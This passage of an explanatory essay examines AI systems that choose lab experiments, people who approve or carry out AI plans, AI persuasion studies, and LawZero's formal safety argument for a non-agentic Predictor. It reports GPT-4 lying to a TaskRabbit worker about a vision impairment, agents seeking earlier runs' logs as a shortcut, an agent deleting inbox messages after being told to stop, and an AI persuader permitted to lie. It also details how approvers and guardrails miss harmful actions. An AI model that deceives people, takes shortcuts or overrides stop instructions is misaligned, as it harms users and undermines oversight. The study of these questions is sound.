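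At Ginkgo, people still did a lot besides loading the machines. When GPT-5 noted that repeat measurements varied too much, the staff changed the stock solutions, which let the robots measure ingredients more precisely. GPT-5 also requested new ingredients, and the staff bought many of those that were commercially available. Halfway through, the staff switched to different DNA and a better way of preparing the cell contents. They also gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed laboratory records and the paper describing the previous record. The next round's results were much better, but so many things had changed at once that nobody can say how much each one helped.

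Even the record of $422 came from tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes. The same mixture made only about a tenth as much protein per litre in the robots' plates, where reactions usually get less oxygen than in these tubes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that human oversight was needed to improve protocols and handle reagents.

| Role | Robin | GPT-5 with Red Queen Bio | GPT-5 with Ginkgo |
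|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | People named the disease | People asked for more colonies | People asked for cheaper protein |
| Selecting the experiment | Robin, with changes by people | GPT-5 | GPT-5, using ingredients that staff supplied |
| Approving it | People, by choosing from the list | Nobody in particular; scientists, by going ahead | Mostly software |
| Executing it | People | People | Robots, with people preparing and loading supplies |
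| Learning from the result | Robin, with analysis prompts from people | GPT-5, from the best results | GPT-5, later with detailed machine records |

### What the robots changed

In this pair of projects, GPT-5 had a greater variety of actions available when people carried out the experiments than when robots did. It could change the temperature, add a protein halfway through or have someone spin the cells in a centrifuge, because a trained scientist can follow unfamiliar written instructions. At Ginkgo, where robots ran the experiments, the staff wrote the robots' procedures and let GPT-5 choose only the ingredients and amounts.

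This advantage may not last. Red Queen Bio also worked with the company Robot on Rails on a robot that turns plain English instructions into movements. The robot and human scientists each ran the standard cloning method and one of GPT-5's improved recipes. The new recipe did 2.39 times as well as the standard one when humans ran it and 2.13 times as well when the robot did. An AI that saw only these ratios would have learned much the same from the robot as from the humans.

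However, the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies, which makes comparisons less reliable. Chance typically changes the count by about 10% when a recipe averages 100 colonies, and by about 32% when it averages 10. This test is the only one in the two projects that directly compares human and robot execution. Because it used recipes that GPT-5 had already chosen, it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would choose better experiments over several rounds if humans or a robot ran them.

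The robots' main advantage was the number of experiments they could run at once. The scientists tested about nine recipes per round, and the robots tested about 4,900. But each of the robots' rounds took about a month on average, and still about 20 days towards the end, whereas a cycle of the cloning experiment took a day or two.

Software caught most of the mistakes in GPT-5's designs for Ginkgo. It checked that each plate had the necessary controls, allowed ingredients and possible volumes. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed this check. Two bad plates out of 480 still got through, and the staff discovered the errors only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 had put too much liquid in the wells, and the staff updated the software to prevent this from happening again. In the other, it had converted the units wrongly, so the only ingredients it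 added were two sugars, and the wells made no protein. A biologist mixing the ingredients by hand might have noticed the second error, but might also have missed it if tired after dozens of plates.

They also had another language model play a senior scientist and score the designs before the robots ran them. High scores weren't clearly associated with better results. The test concerned quality rather than danger, so it provides little evidence about Scientist AI's guardrail, but it is a reason not to assume that one AI's opinion of another's experiment is informative.

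Robots can help an AI notice problems with how an experiment was run. *Who's Working On It?*, a post about AI-controlled experiments, argues that an AI needs records of how physical work goes wrong, not just the tidy results people produce after sorting out the problems. In later rounds, the Ginkgo laboratory gave GPT-5 lists of liquid-handling errors, batch numbers and actual incubation times. Similar records would have helped the AI in the earlier example, which didn't know that its technician had picked the healthiest cells.

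Access to more records also carries a risk. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) asked AI agents to discover the laws of simulated worlds by experimenting in them. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the laws from new experiments, so the researchers had to block access to those logs. An AI that sees only what a technician types in has fewer such shortcuts, but it also knows less about what happened in the laboratory.

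In both OpenAI projects, people had about the same number of chances to stop and reconsider between rounds, but much more happened in each round at Ginkgo. A scientist at Red Queen Bio could also refuse any single recipe while preparing it. Ginkgo's staff could refuse to load the machines, but they were handling bulk supplies and would have had to look up what each well was for. Both tasks were harmless, so neither project tests whether anyone would have refused a dangerous experiment.

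We can't attribute all these differences to the robots, because the projects also had different tasks, different measures of success and very different numbers of experiments. At Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 had fixed prompts, which OpenAI thinks made it keep exploring new ideas when it could have been improving the good ones. At Ginkgo, it eventually had internet access and a scientific paper about its exact problem. A fair comparison would give the same AI the same task and budget, and change only whether humans or robots carried out its experiments.

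### Will AIs that run their own experiments win?

Gwern predicts that people will systematically prefer agent AIs to tool AIs unless the agents are considerably worse. Part of the argument is that an agent can do whatever a tool can by taking no other actions, so a well-trained agent should never do worse. It can often do better because it can look for the data it needs. For example, AlphaGo learned from human games of Go until it could play like a professional, but became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that people had never reached.

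In all these laboratory projects, an AI chose at least some of the experiments or hypotheses to test, even when people did the lab work. If choosing its own data makes an AI smarter, GPT-5 could get this benefit at Red Queen Bio without controlling a robot. The possible gain in intelligence is therefore a reason to let AIs choose experiments, but a much weaker reason to replace the technicians.

More freedom doesn't always help, either. In another of Rowstron and Chadha's simulations, the agents had to find the best mixture of 40 compounds, and lost points if they ran too many experiments. Letting the agents write their own programs helped surprisingly little by itself. With this freedom, one model found the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments per attempt, while another ran about 35. In a real laboratory, the extra experiments would cost money.

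Gwern's economic argument bears more directly on who carries out the experiments. It relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step takes. If human supervisors account for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, the system can become at most twice as fast while they stay. As AI gets faster, the human share of the delay grows, and so does the incentive to remove the humans.

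In biology, though, the slowest step is often a natural process, such as cell growth, rather than the work of the AI or the technician. Suppose each round takes 24 hours, with one hour for the AI to choose the experiment, three for a technician to set it up and 20 for the cells to grow. A robot that set up the experiment instantly would cut this to 21 hours, making the laboratory only 14% faster. Google DeepMind similarly points out that automation can't speed up cell growth or chemical reactions. It says that AI has made ideas easy to generate while testing remains slow and expensive, and that this gap is widening in most fields.

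Amdahl's law doesn't account for the main advantage robots gave Ginkgo, which was running thousands of experiments in parallel. The earlier search for a drug's lowest effective dose needed either 10 tests in sequence or 999 planned in advance. If each test takes a day, a technician needs up to 10 days for the sequence, while a robotic laboratory can run all 999 tests at once and finish in one day. If a sample costs a few cents, the robotic laboratory is clearly the better choice. If each sample is a piece of a patient's tumour, there may not be 999 of them, and choosing the tests carefully matters far more than speed.

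Ginkgo's task suited robots well because every experiment followed the same steps and the result was a fluorescence reading. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Jason Kelly of Ginkgo says the system beat the record by running experiments around the clock and sharing data between many parallel hypotheses, not by being smarter than scientists. He also claims automation can provide ten times as much data per dollar, but his company sells automation.

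So Gwern's prediction looks plausible for cheap, repetitive experiments with a clear measure of success. Companies are acting as if they believe it. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories, and Red Queen Bio began building a robot while its scientists were doing the work. But none of these projects shows a robotic laboratory beating a human one on the same problem with the same budget. Google DeepMind says that automated laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are still at an early stage. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that evidence for the complete cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal, and describes a future in which scientists still choose which experiments to pursue.

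Gwern also expects people to add less as AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, people mainly chose between the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes. The liver drugs may be an early sign of the same change, but Robin's analysis suggests that people can still catch large discrepancies. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models probably need less help.

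### The price of a slow loop

The delay from having humans run the experiments is a drawback, but it could also make the work safer. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software malfunctioned and lost money faster than people could work out the problem and intervene. A trading firm can't involve many people in its decisions and stay profitable, so it also can't rely on them to stop a disaster. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that runs nine experiments and then waits for a person can waste or damage much less before someone notices a problem than one that runs 4,900.

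Delay protects people only from harms that build up gradually. If a single experiment could create a dangerous virus, delaying the next one makes little difference. Delay also helps only if someone uses the time to review the plans. Reading nine recipes at ten minutes each takes an hour and a half, but reading 4,900 at one minute each takes about 82 hours, or two working weeks. A laboratory could therefore slow its robots considerably and still have nobody who knew what they were doing.

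One Google DeepMind researcher expects scientists to start the day by reviewing experiments that their agents ran overnight. This review would be a good way to catch a misleading result, but it would come too late for the scientists to refuse the experiment.

During the delay, the laboratory pays wages, loses results, and may lose a patent to a competitor that didn't wait. Patients who need the drug also wait longer for it. But if the delay prevents an accident, most of the benefit may go to people who have no connection with the laboratory. A laboratory that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to move faster than is best for everyone. Even a careful director might move too fast if she expected a less careful rival to get there first.

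A law requiring the same review from every laboratory would remove some of this pressure, though rivals in other countries could ignore it. Public funders could also pay for the review. Google DeepMind wants governments to invest in automated laboratories that many researchers can use and reports that the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of facilities. Funders could require a review of risky experiments from anyone using such facilities. Taxpayers would then pay much of the cost, and researchers who shared a facility would at least face the same delay.

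Slowing all experiments down equally would be wasteful. Another mixture of salt, sugar and fluorescent protein needs much less scrutiny than a change to a virus, and delaying vaccine research could lead to deaths. Software could let routine experiments through and send unusual ones to a person, if it could reliably tell them apart.

Review delays research least when experiments already have to wait for laboratory time. If an experiment has to wait a week, someone can spend a day of that week checking it without delaying the result. Automated laboratories would shorten the wait, and a day of checking would then start to delay the work.

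## People who carry out or approve an AI's plans

Checking an experiment before it runs helps only if someone could recognise a bad one and stop it. This person might be the director who approves it or the technician who carries it out. Outside science, people have been doing physical work for AIs since at least 2023. In several cases, we know who set the goal, who chose the steps and what the workers knew.

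### Working for an AI

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. According to the instructions excerpted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, would restock or inspect the shop for an hourly fee. Claude chose what to sell and what to charge, and emailed Andon Labs when it needed physical help. The staff who came knew they were working for an AI.

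*Discovering Agents* treats a system as an agent if it adapts when the effects of its actions change. Claude did so inconsistently, for reasons unrelated to who stocked the shelves. It began taking pre-orders after an employee suggested them, but it kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had free ones.

Andon Labs has since opened a real shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave an AI called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna then advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes its shops and cafés as having no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). That may be true of the daily decisions, but people decided to open the shop, set its budget and chose its goal. Andon Labs also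 remains the legal employer of the staff.

In the best-known case, people did more of the work than most retellings suggest. In 2023, GPT-4 persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. ARC Evals, which ran the test, later published the transcript. The researchers told GPT-4 to hire someone to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and gave it a TaskRabbit login, $250 and a false name. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it directed. At one point GPT-4 planned to hand a CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. The researcher replaced that step with the idea of asking the worker.

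The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should make up an excuse, then told him that it had a vision impairment. He sent the answer, but by then the CAPTCHA had expired. People had supplied the goal and the idea of asking him, but GPT-4 invented the lie. Of the two people who acted for GPT-4, one knew all about the test, while the worker thought he was helping someone who couldn't see well.

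By 2026, an AI could hire people online without a researcher clicking through the website for it. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February, lets software advertise jobs to people and pay them. Jobs mentioned in the company's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, include taking photographs in shops, picking up supplies and running an AI-managed laundromat.

It is hard to tell how many of the employers are AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 jobs and found that 99 came through software connections and the rest through the website. But people can also post through software, and bots can use the website. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all those who had used software. Workers could read a description of each job but couldn't see its wider purpose. The clearest abuse Mehta and Deshkumar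 found came from people who used the site to recruit help for their own schemes.

Three months later, YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, looked at 779 jobs, nearly all from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labeled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an agent or bot. YeckehZaare warns that these labels can't show who designed or supervised a job.

If robots had replaced the workers in all these cases, Claude would still have run its shop, and GPT-4 would still have been trying to open its account. The workers were agents too, since they were earning money. But their wages explain only why somebody stocked Claude's shelves, not why the shop sold tungsten cubes at a loss. An AI's reliance on people shows that it couldn't do those tasks itself, but not whether it had a goal. The fact that people carry out Scientist AI's suggestions therefore can't prove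 its critics right that it is an agent, or its defenders right that it is safe.

People can refuse to carry out or approve an AI's plan, but they need to know enough about it to see a reason to. A technician who reads that an experiment will make a virus spread more easily can object, but a contractor who receives an order for one ordinary ingredient has nothing to object to. Asking questions doesn't always help, because the AI can lie, as it did when the TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot.

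### What people approve

In the second phase of the shop project, Anthropic gave Claude no way to pay for anything, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) also describes two bad plans that employees stopped by joining the conversation. One was a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. The other was an offer to hire a colleague as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. The employees were right to stop both plans, but this depended on someone who knew the law happening to read the conversation.

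Claude also had an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which had been enthusiastic about the onions. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that it shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, as one would expect from two copies of the same model. Scientist AI's guardrail could likewise share the blind spots of the system it checks, although it would have no sales targets.

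Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so we can't tell from this figure how often people approve a harmful one.

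Anthropic also ran a test with dangerous commands, which the software company Hyrax describes on its blog. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used this comparison to justify making automatic review the default, so an independent test would be useful.

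Each additional reviewer would help only a little. If two people each stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they stop about 25%. It would take 16 such people to stop 90%. In practice it would probably take more, because people tend to miss the same things.

Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, a much higher rate than for individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests with little scrutiny. That may be right, but plans could also be wrong more often or involve more matters of taste. In a laboratory, asking the director about a whole plan might still be better than interrupting her at every step.

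Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people with no professional software background. In a simulated day, an AI assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another left these decisions to a model. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

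The third group did worst, even though its members could think calmly beforehand and then faced only 11 requests on average. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the request arrived, and then they often said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

| Who reviewed the actions | What the AI was trying to do | Share that got through |
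|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | Run dangerous commands | 86% |
| Anthropic's classifier | Run dangerous commands | 11% |
| People asked about every action | Go beyond the user's request | About 40% |
| A model | Go beyond the user's request | About 46% |
| People who set rules in advance | Go beyond the user's request | About 60% |

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the people who saw the fewest requests let the most through. Software was much better than people at spotting dangerous commands, but slightly worse at spotting unwanted actions. A classifier can learn what a dangerous command looks like, but whether you wanted an email sent depends on what you had in mind. Judging an experiment involves both kinds of problem.

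Few developers check afterwards, either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, only 20% kept or reviewed records of what their agents had done.

A scientist judging an experiment in her own field might do better than these reviewers. The scientist who rechecked Robin's drug result caught a large discrepancy, but did so by reanalysing the data, which takes far more effort than approving a request.

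### Being talked into it

The assistants in these tests mostly just asked for permission. An AI could also argue for its request, and AIs have become very good at arguing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. Compared with a chat about something else, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AIs by 12.9.

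The last experiment involved real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could barely tell them apart, as the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought the other side had made things up.

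When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again, typically ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring for elections, but less so for laboratories, because the director needs to stay persuaded only until the technician starts work.

Covert persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have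 such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of powerful AI persuasion outside studies.

A laboratory director who asks an AI every morning which experiment to run raises the subject herself and wants to hear the AI's reasons. In that respect she is closer to the people who had the single open conversation. But she probably knows more about tumours than most people know about economic policy.

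### Advice from a system with nothing to gain

A persuader chooses words for their effect on the listener. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes the instructions for an AI persuader. The AI was instructed to build rapport with a participant and win them over to one answer, and it was allowed to lie if that helped. It was never to change its answer, whether or not it was correct. Such an AI will keep adapting its arguments until the listener gives in or time runs out.

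An honest Predictor isn't trying to persuade the director, so its skill at persuasion matters less. As in the example of the reversed list, its estimates don't depend on what she will do with them, so it won't search for a better argument if she refuses a test.

An AI that only informs people may still influence them as much as one that tries to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI presented 2,193 Americans with evidence against a conspiracy theory they believed. When the researchers told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them, it still reduced belief about as much. The effect shrank substantially only when they told it to persuade without using facts or arguments. The AI that informed people still presented counterarguments, so it did more than give a probability. But a director will usually want reasons as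 well as a number, and the reasons an honest AI gives to inform her could influence her as much as a deliberate attempt at persuasion.

Knowing an adviser's motives may sometimes help people resist persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 UK policy issues. Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while merely labelling it as an AI did little. Costello and colleagues also told some people about the AI's aim, but found that this didn't substantially reduce its effect. Perhaps a warning matters less when the evidence is strong, because the facts don't depend on who presents them.

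A warning about an AI's motives doesn't protect against its unintentional errors. Suppose the Predictor has no data on a contaminated batch of some chemical, and predicts that an experiment with it is almost certainly safe. The prediction isn't deceptive, and earlier ones have never misled the director, so she has good reason to trust it and may not check.

If the Predictor correctly gives each of 100 experiments a 95% chance of being harmless, about five will probably do harm. The person approving the experiments can't know in advance which five, even if the Predictor is honest. She has to decide whether a 5% risk is acceptable for each experiment, which depends on whether the likely harm is a spoiled sample or an infected technician.

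### Control that someone can check

"Approval" covers both a director who redesigns half the experiments and one who just clicks a button. An inspector could tell them apart by looking at what each director did.

To find out whether the director understands an experiment, the inspector could hide the AI's explanation and ask her what the experiment does, what result she expects and what might go wrong. For a tougher test, the inspector could add bad proposals to the list, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and count how many she stops. Her usual refusal rate is less informative, because a director whose AI makes good proposals might have no reason to refuse any. But if she stops only one planted proposal in seven, about the rate Anthropic's testers managed, her approval provides little assurance.

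She also needs an alternative to the experiment she is refusing. If her funding depends on a result by Friday and the AI has suggested only one experiment, she can't refuse it without putting the laboratory at risk. The inspector could ask whether she has money and equipment set aside for experiments the AI didn't suggest, and whether she has ever run one.

Time is the easiest condition to check, because the inspector can compare the number of proposals with the hours the director has to read them. The laboratory could limit the number of proposals and the length of the AI's arguments for them, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write like a human. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions go ahead, asking about risky ones and forbidding some entirely. It also suggests that agents confirm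 the goal and scope before they start, when changing course is still easy.

Finally, a refusal has to change what happens. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox, even after she told it to stop. Her instructions were only text, and the agent could delete messages without her approval. Claude's shop had a better arrangement, because Claude had no means of payment and couldn't buy anything by ignoring an instruction. A laboratory could have equipment that won't start until the director unlocks it. The inspector could ask the director to refuse a harmless experiment, then see whether someone runs it anyway or proposes it again a week later under another name.

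The person approving an AI's plan is under less pressure when a mistake can be undone. Coding agents can save a copy of the files before they change anything, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends. Nobody can restore a used tumour sample or recapture a virus that has escaped, so experiments with irreversible effects like these need the most careful approval beforehand.

### When the people in control are the danger

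A director who wants to build a weapon could still pass all these tests. She would understand the experiments, take her time over them and refuse the ones that didn't help her, so giving her better control would make the laboratory more dangerous.

In April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that concentration of power is "probably even more likely" than loss of control. He fears that a small group could use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship. AI would help the group watch its opponents, shape public opinion and develop weapons, which he thinks would make the dictatorship much harder to remove than earlier ones.

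Bengio ranks the dangers this way partly because he now sees a technical way to avoid unintended loss of control, which leaves deliberate misuse as the larger share of the danger. The ranking therefore depends on how well his proposal works, and he didn't give a probability for either outcome. Someone who doubted the proposal could worry as much about dictatorship as he does and still rank loss of control first.

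He said his mathematical guarantees concern an AI that does harm of its own accord because of goals nobody meant it to have. They don't cover "bad people" using the AI to do harm. He also said somebody who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself.

Honesty might even make Scientist AI more useful to a dictator. Rulers often get bad information because their subordinates are afraid of them or want something. A Predictor with no such motives would show a dictator which plans were likely to fail. A guardrail might block these answers, but only as long as the dictator couldn't switch it off.

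In the past, people like this have needed soldiers, police and technicians, some of whom refused to help. Robots could remove that obstacle, and so could dividing a plan into small jobs, like those on RentAHuman, whose purpose the workers can't see. AI persuasion could make the remaining people more willing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could strengthen whoever can afford the best systems, or the companies that build them and decide which positions they argue for. They add that cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

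More than one person therefore needs the power to refuse. A laboratory could tell its technicians the purpose of an experiment as well as the procedure, and give an ethics committee its own key to the equipment. Bengio wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others. He would like control to be spread beyond one or two companies or governments.

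Spreading control creates its own risk if it lets more people act alone. Suppose 100 groups each had a powerful AI with no restrictions, and each had a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one would misuse it that year is 63%. Bengio instead envisions countries deciding together how to use AI, so that a government with bad aims would have to win over the others. Such an agreement would also need a way to detect a member that had secretly removed the guardrail from its own copy.

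## Retraining on the results: LawZero's 2026 safety argument

People who approve an AI's plans miss many of the harmful ones, so it matters a great deal whether the AI would skew its estimates to get a plan approved. In 2026 LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded, published a formal argument that an AI trained in a particular way is very unlikely to do this.

The safety argument in Bengio and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* covers only the Predictor. It relies on substantial assumptions about the data, which an experiment loop keeps changing, but on none about who carries out the AI's suggestions.

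### Training on a fixed dataset

Developers collect a dataset, stop adding to it, and train the Predictor to match the posterior for that dataset. The training error, J, is zero only if every answer matches.

Before training, software sorts the records into two kinds. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as somebody's claim. If a technician types that nine of ten samples responded, the dataset records that he reported this on a certain date. The Predictor separately assigns a probability to whether nine samples really responded. This could help with the technician who picked only healthy cells, provided that something else in the data gave a reason to doubt him.

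The most important requirement is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its released answers cause. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences. Developers can penalise it for giving an explosion a 20% chance when the posterior is 5%, but not for giving an answer that led to an explosion.

Bengio and colleagues make this precise by shuffling the possible futures. A permitted shuffle, σ, rearranges the futures without changing the past or any initial probabilities. If the training score J satisfies J(σQ) = J(Q) for every Predictor Q and every permitted shuffle, it can't favour one of two interchangeable futures over the other.

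In their example, a marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor assigns a step to the right any probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true probability. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct, so a Predictor could use its choice of forecast to steer the marker. To bring it to position 10, the Predictor would forecast a 75% chance of a step to the right whenever the marker was left of 10, and a 25% chance whenever it was right of 10.

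Swapping left and right is a permitted shuffle here. If a Predictor unaffected by the swap gives 75% at position 5, it must give 25% at position −5. Steering to 10 requires 75% at both positions, so this Predictor can't do it. It could still steer to 0, which the swap leaves in place. LawZero acknowledges this gap and that the condition is hard to test from outside. It imposes the condition on the training process because a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly violate it.

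### The scaffold and its guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if nothing is released. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise that probability too much.

If the limit is a doubling of the odds, the scaffold withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 5%, because the odds rise more than fivefold, from 1:99 to 1:19. It releases an answer that raises the chance from 50% to 54%, because the odds rise by only 17%, although the chance of harm rises by the same four percentage points. The method also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is wrong if the answer would have warned a technician about a contaminated batch.

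Bengio and colleagues concede part of the critics' claim that the agency has only moved. They consider the objection that a competitive AI would have to run experiments and gather information, and reply that agency can be located in audited scaffold code or "external human processes". They want to keep the Predictor free of goals.

### The bound

Choose a harmful event, such as the AI escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of that event by more than an agreed limit over the whole period of use. The measure of this is the posterior, not the unknown truth. Training is partly random and could produce many different Predictors, so the theorem concerns a probability:

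P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors are defined using bands of possible Predictors with similar training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks' settings are still random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

The numbers in this illustration are invented.

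| Training error | Dangerous share before training | Training multiplies it by | Trained Predictors in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a million | 2 | 10% |
| Medium | 4 in a million | 10 | 30% |
| Low | 2 in a million | 50 | 60% |

R_shell is 4 in a million and C_bad is 50, so the bound is 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000. The actual probability is the average over the bands, about 72 in a million. The bound is higher because it combines the worst share with the worst multiplier, which here come from different bands. If training multiplied the dangerous share by 250,000, the bound would be 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

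The proof is little more than this sum. The safety argument depends on whether the two factors are small, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

LawZero argues that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio made the same general argument in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, where he said that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

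That number depends almost entirely on the assumption that the mistakes are independent. A single false belief, such as that a certain kind of advice is harmless, could produce the same mistake at all 10,000 moments. If 1% of the Predictors in a band held that belief, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues call their calculation illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem. They also warn that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful mistakes barely affect the training error.

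Hardly any random network predicts well, so in low-error bands R_shell describes networks that are good by luck, like the one whose settings were drawn at random in the earlier thought experiment. It isn't obvious that few of them are dangerous. Researchers could show that R_shell is large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one narrow band, but failing to find any wouldn't show that it is small.

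The case for a small C_bad seems stronger. If no training signal depends on consequences, training can concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if they happen to share a feature that training favours for other reasons. Researchers could look for such features among Predictors with similar errors.

### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude several dangers, most of which could arise in the cancer laboratory:

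- **Misuse.** The director could use honest answers to make a weapon.
- **Honest mistakes and missing evidence.** The dataset might contain nothing about a reagent's toxicity, in which case even a perfect match to the posterior would miss it.
- **Engineered data.** Somebody could choose the records so that an accurate Predictor trained on them does harm.
- **Hostile queries.** An outsider could hide instructions in a document that the laboratory asks about.
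- **Agentic scaffolds.** The code around the Predictor could pursue a goal of its own.
- **Interacting Predictors.** Several laboratories' Predictors could respond to one another's answers, whereas the theorem covers one.

Small risks can also accumulate. If each of ten released answers just under doubles the odds of an accident, and the effects multiply, they raise the odds nearly a thousandfold, even though the guardrail would have passed each one. The paper says that developers must check or assume that the posterior itself stays within the limit over the whole period of use, and it suggests giving the system a risk budget. A laboratory that runs hundreds of experiments would need something like this.

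### From one training run to the next

Suppose developers train Predictor A on everything known in January. Predictor A helps choose 100 tests, and people run them. In June, the developers add the results to the dataset and train Predictor B.

A's training score depends only on the January data, so the new results can't improve it. B's score depends on how well it matches the posterior for the June data, which include the 100 results, but B didn't suggest those tests. If A had suggested only tests with easy results, B's job might have been easier, but A would have gained nothing. The authors give this argument in reply to the worry that a Predictor might manipulate its future data.

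The laboratory can use the results before June if the scaffold includes them in its next question to A. This changes A's answer without retraining A.

The reply is convincing about rewards, but the bound also depends on where B's training starts. If the developers save money by continuing from A's settings, B no longer starts as a random network, and they have to work out R_shell again for networks descended from A. If A was dangerous, the dangerous share at the start could be 100%. Starting afresh avoids this, but according to Wiblin, a version of Scientist AI at the scale of today's leading models would cost billions of dollars.

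### Is the new dataset neutral?

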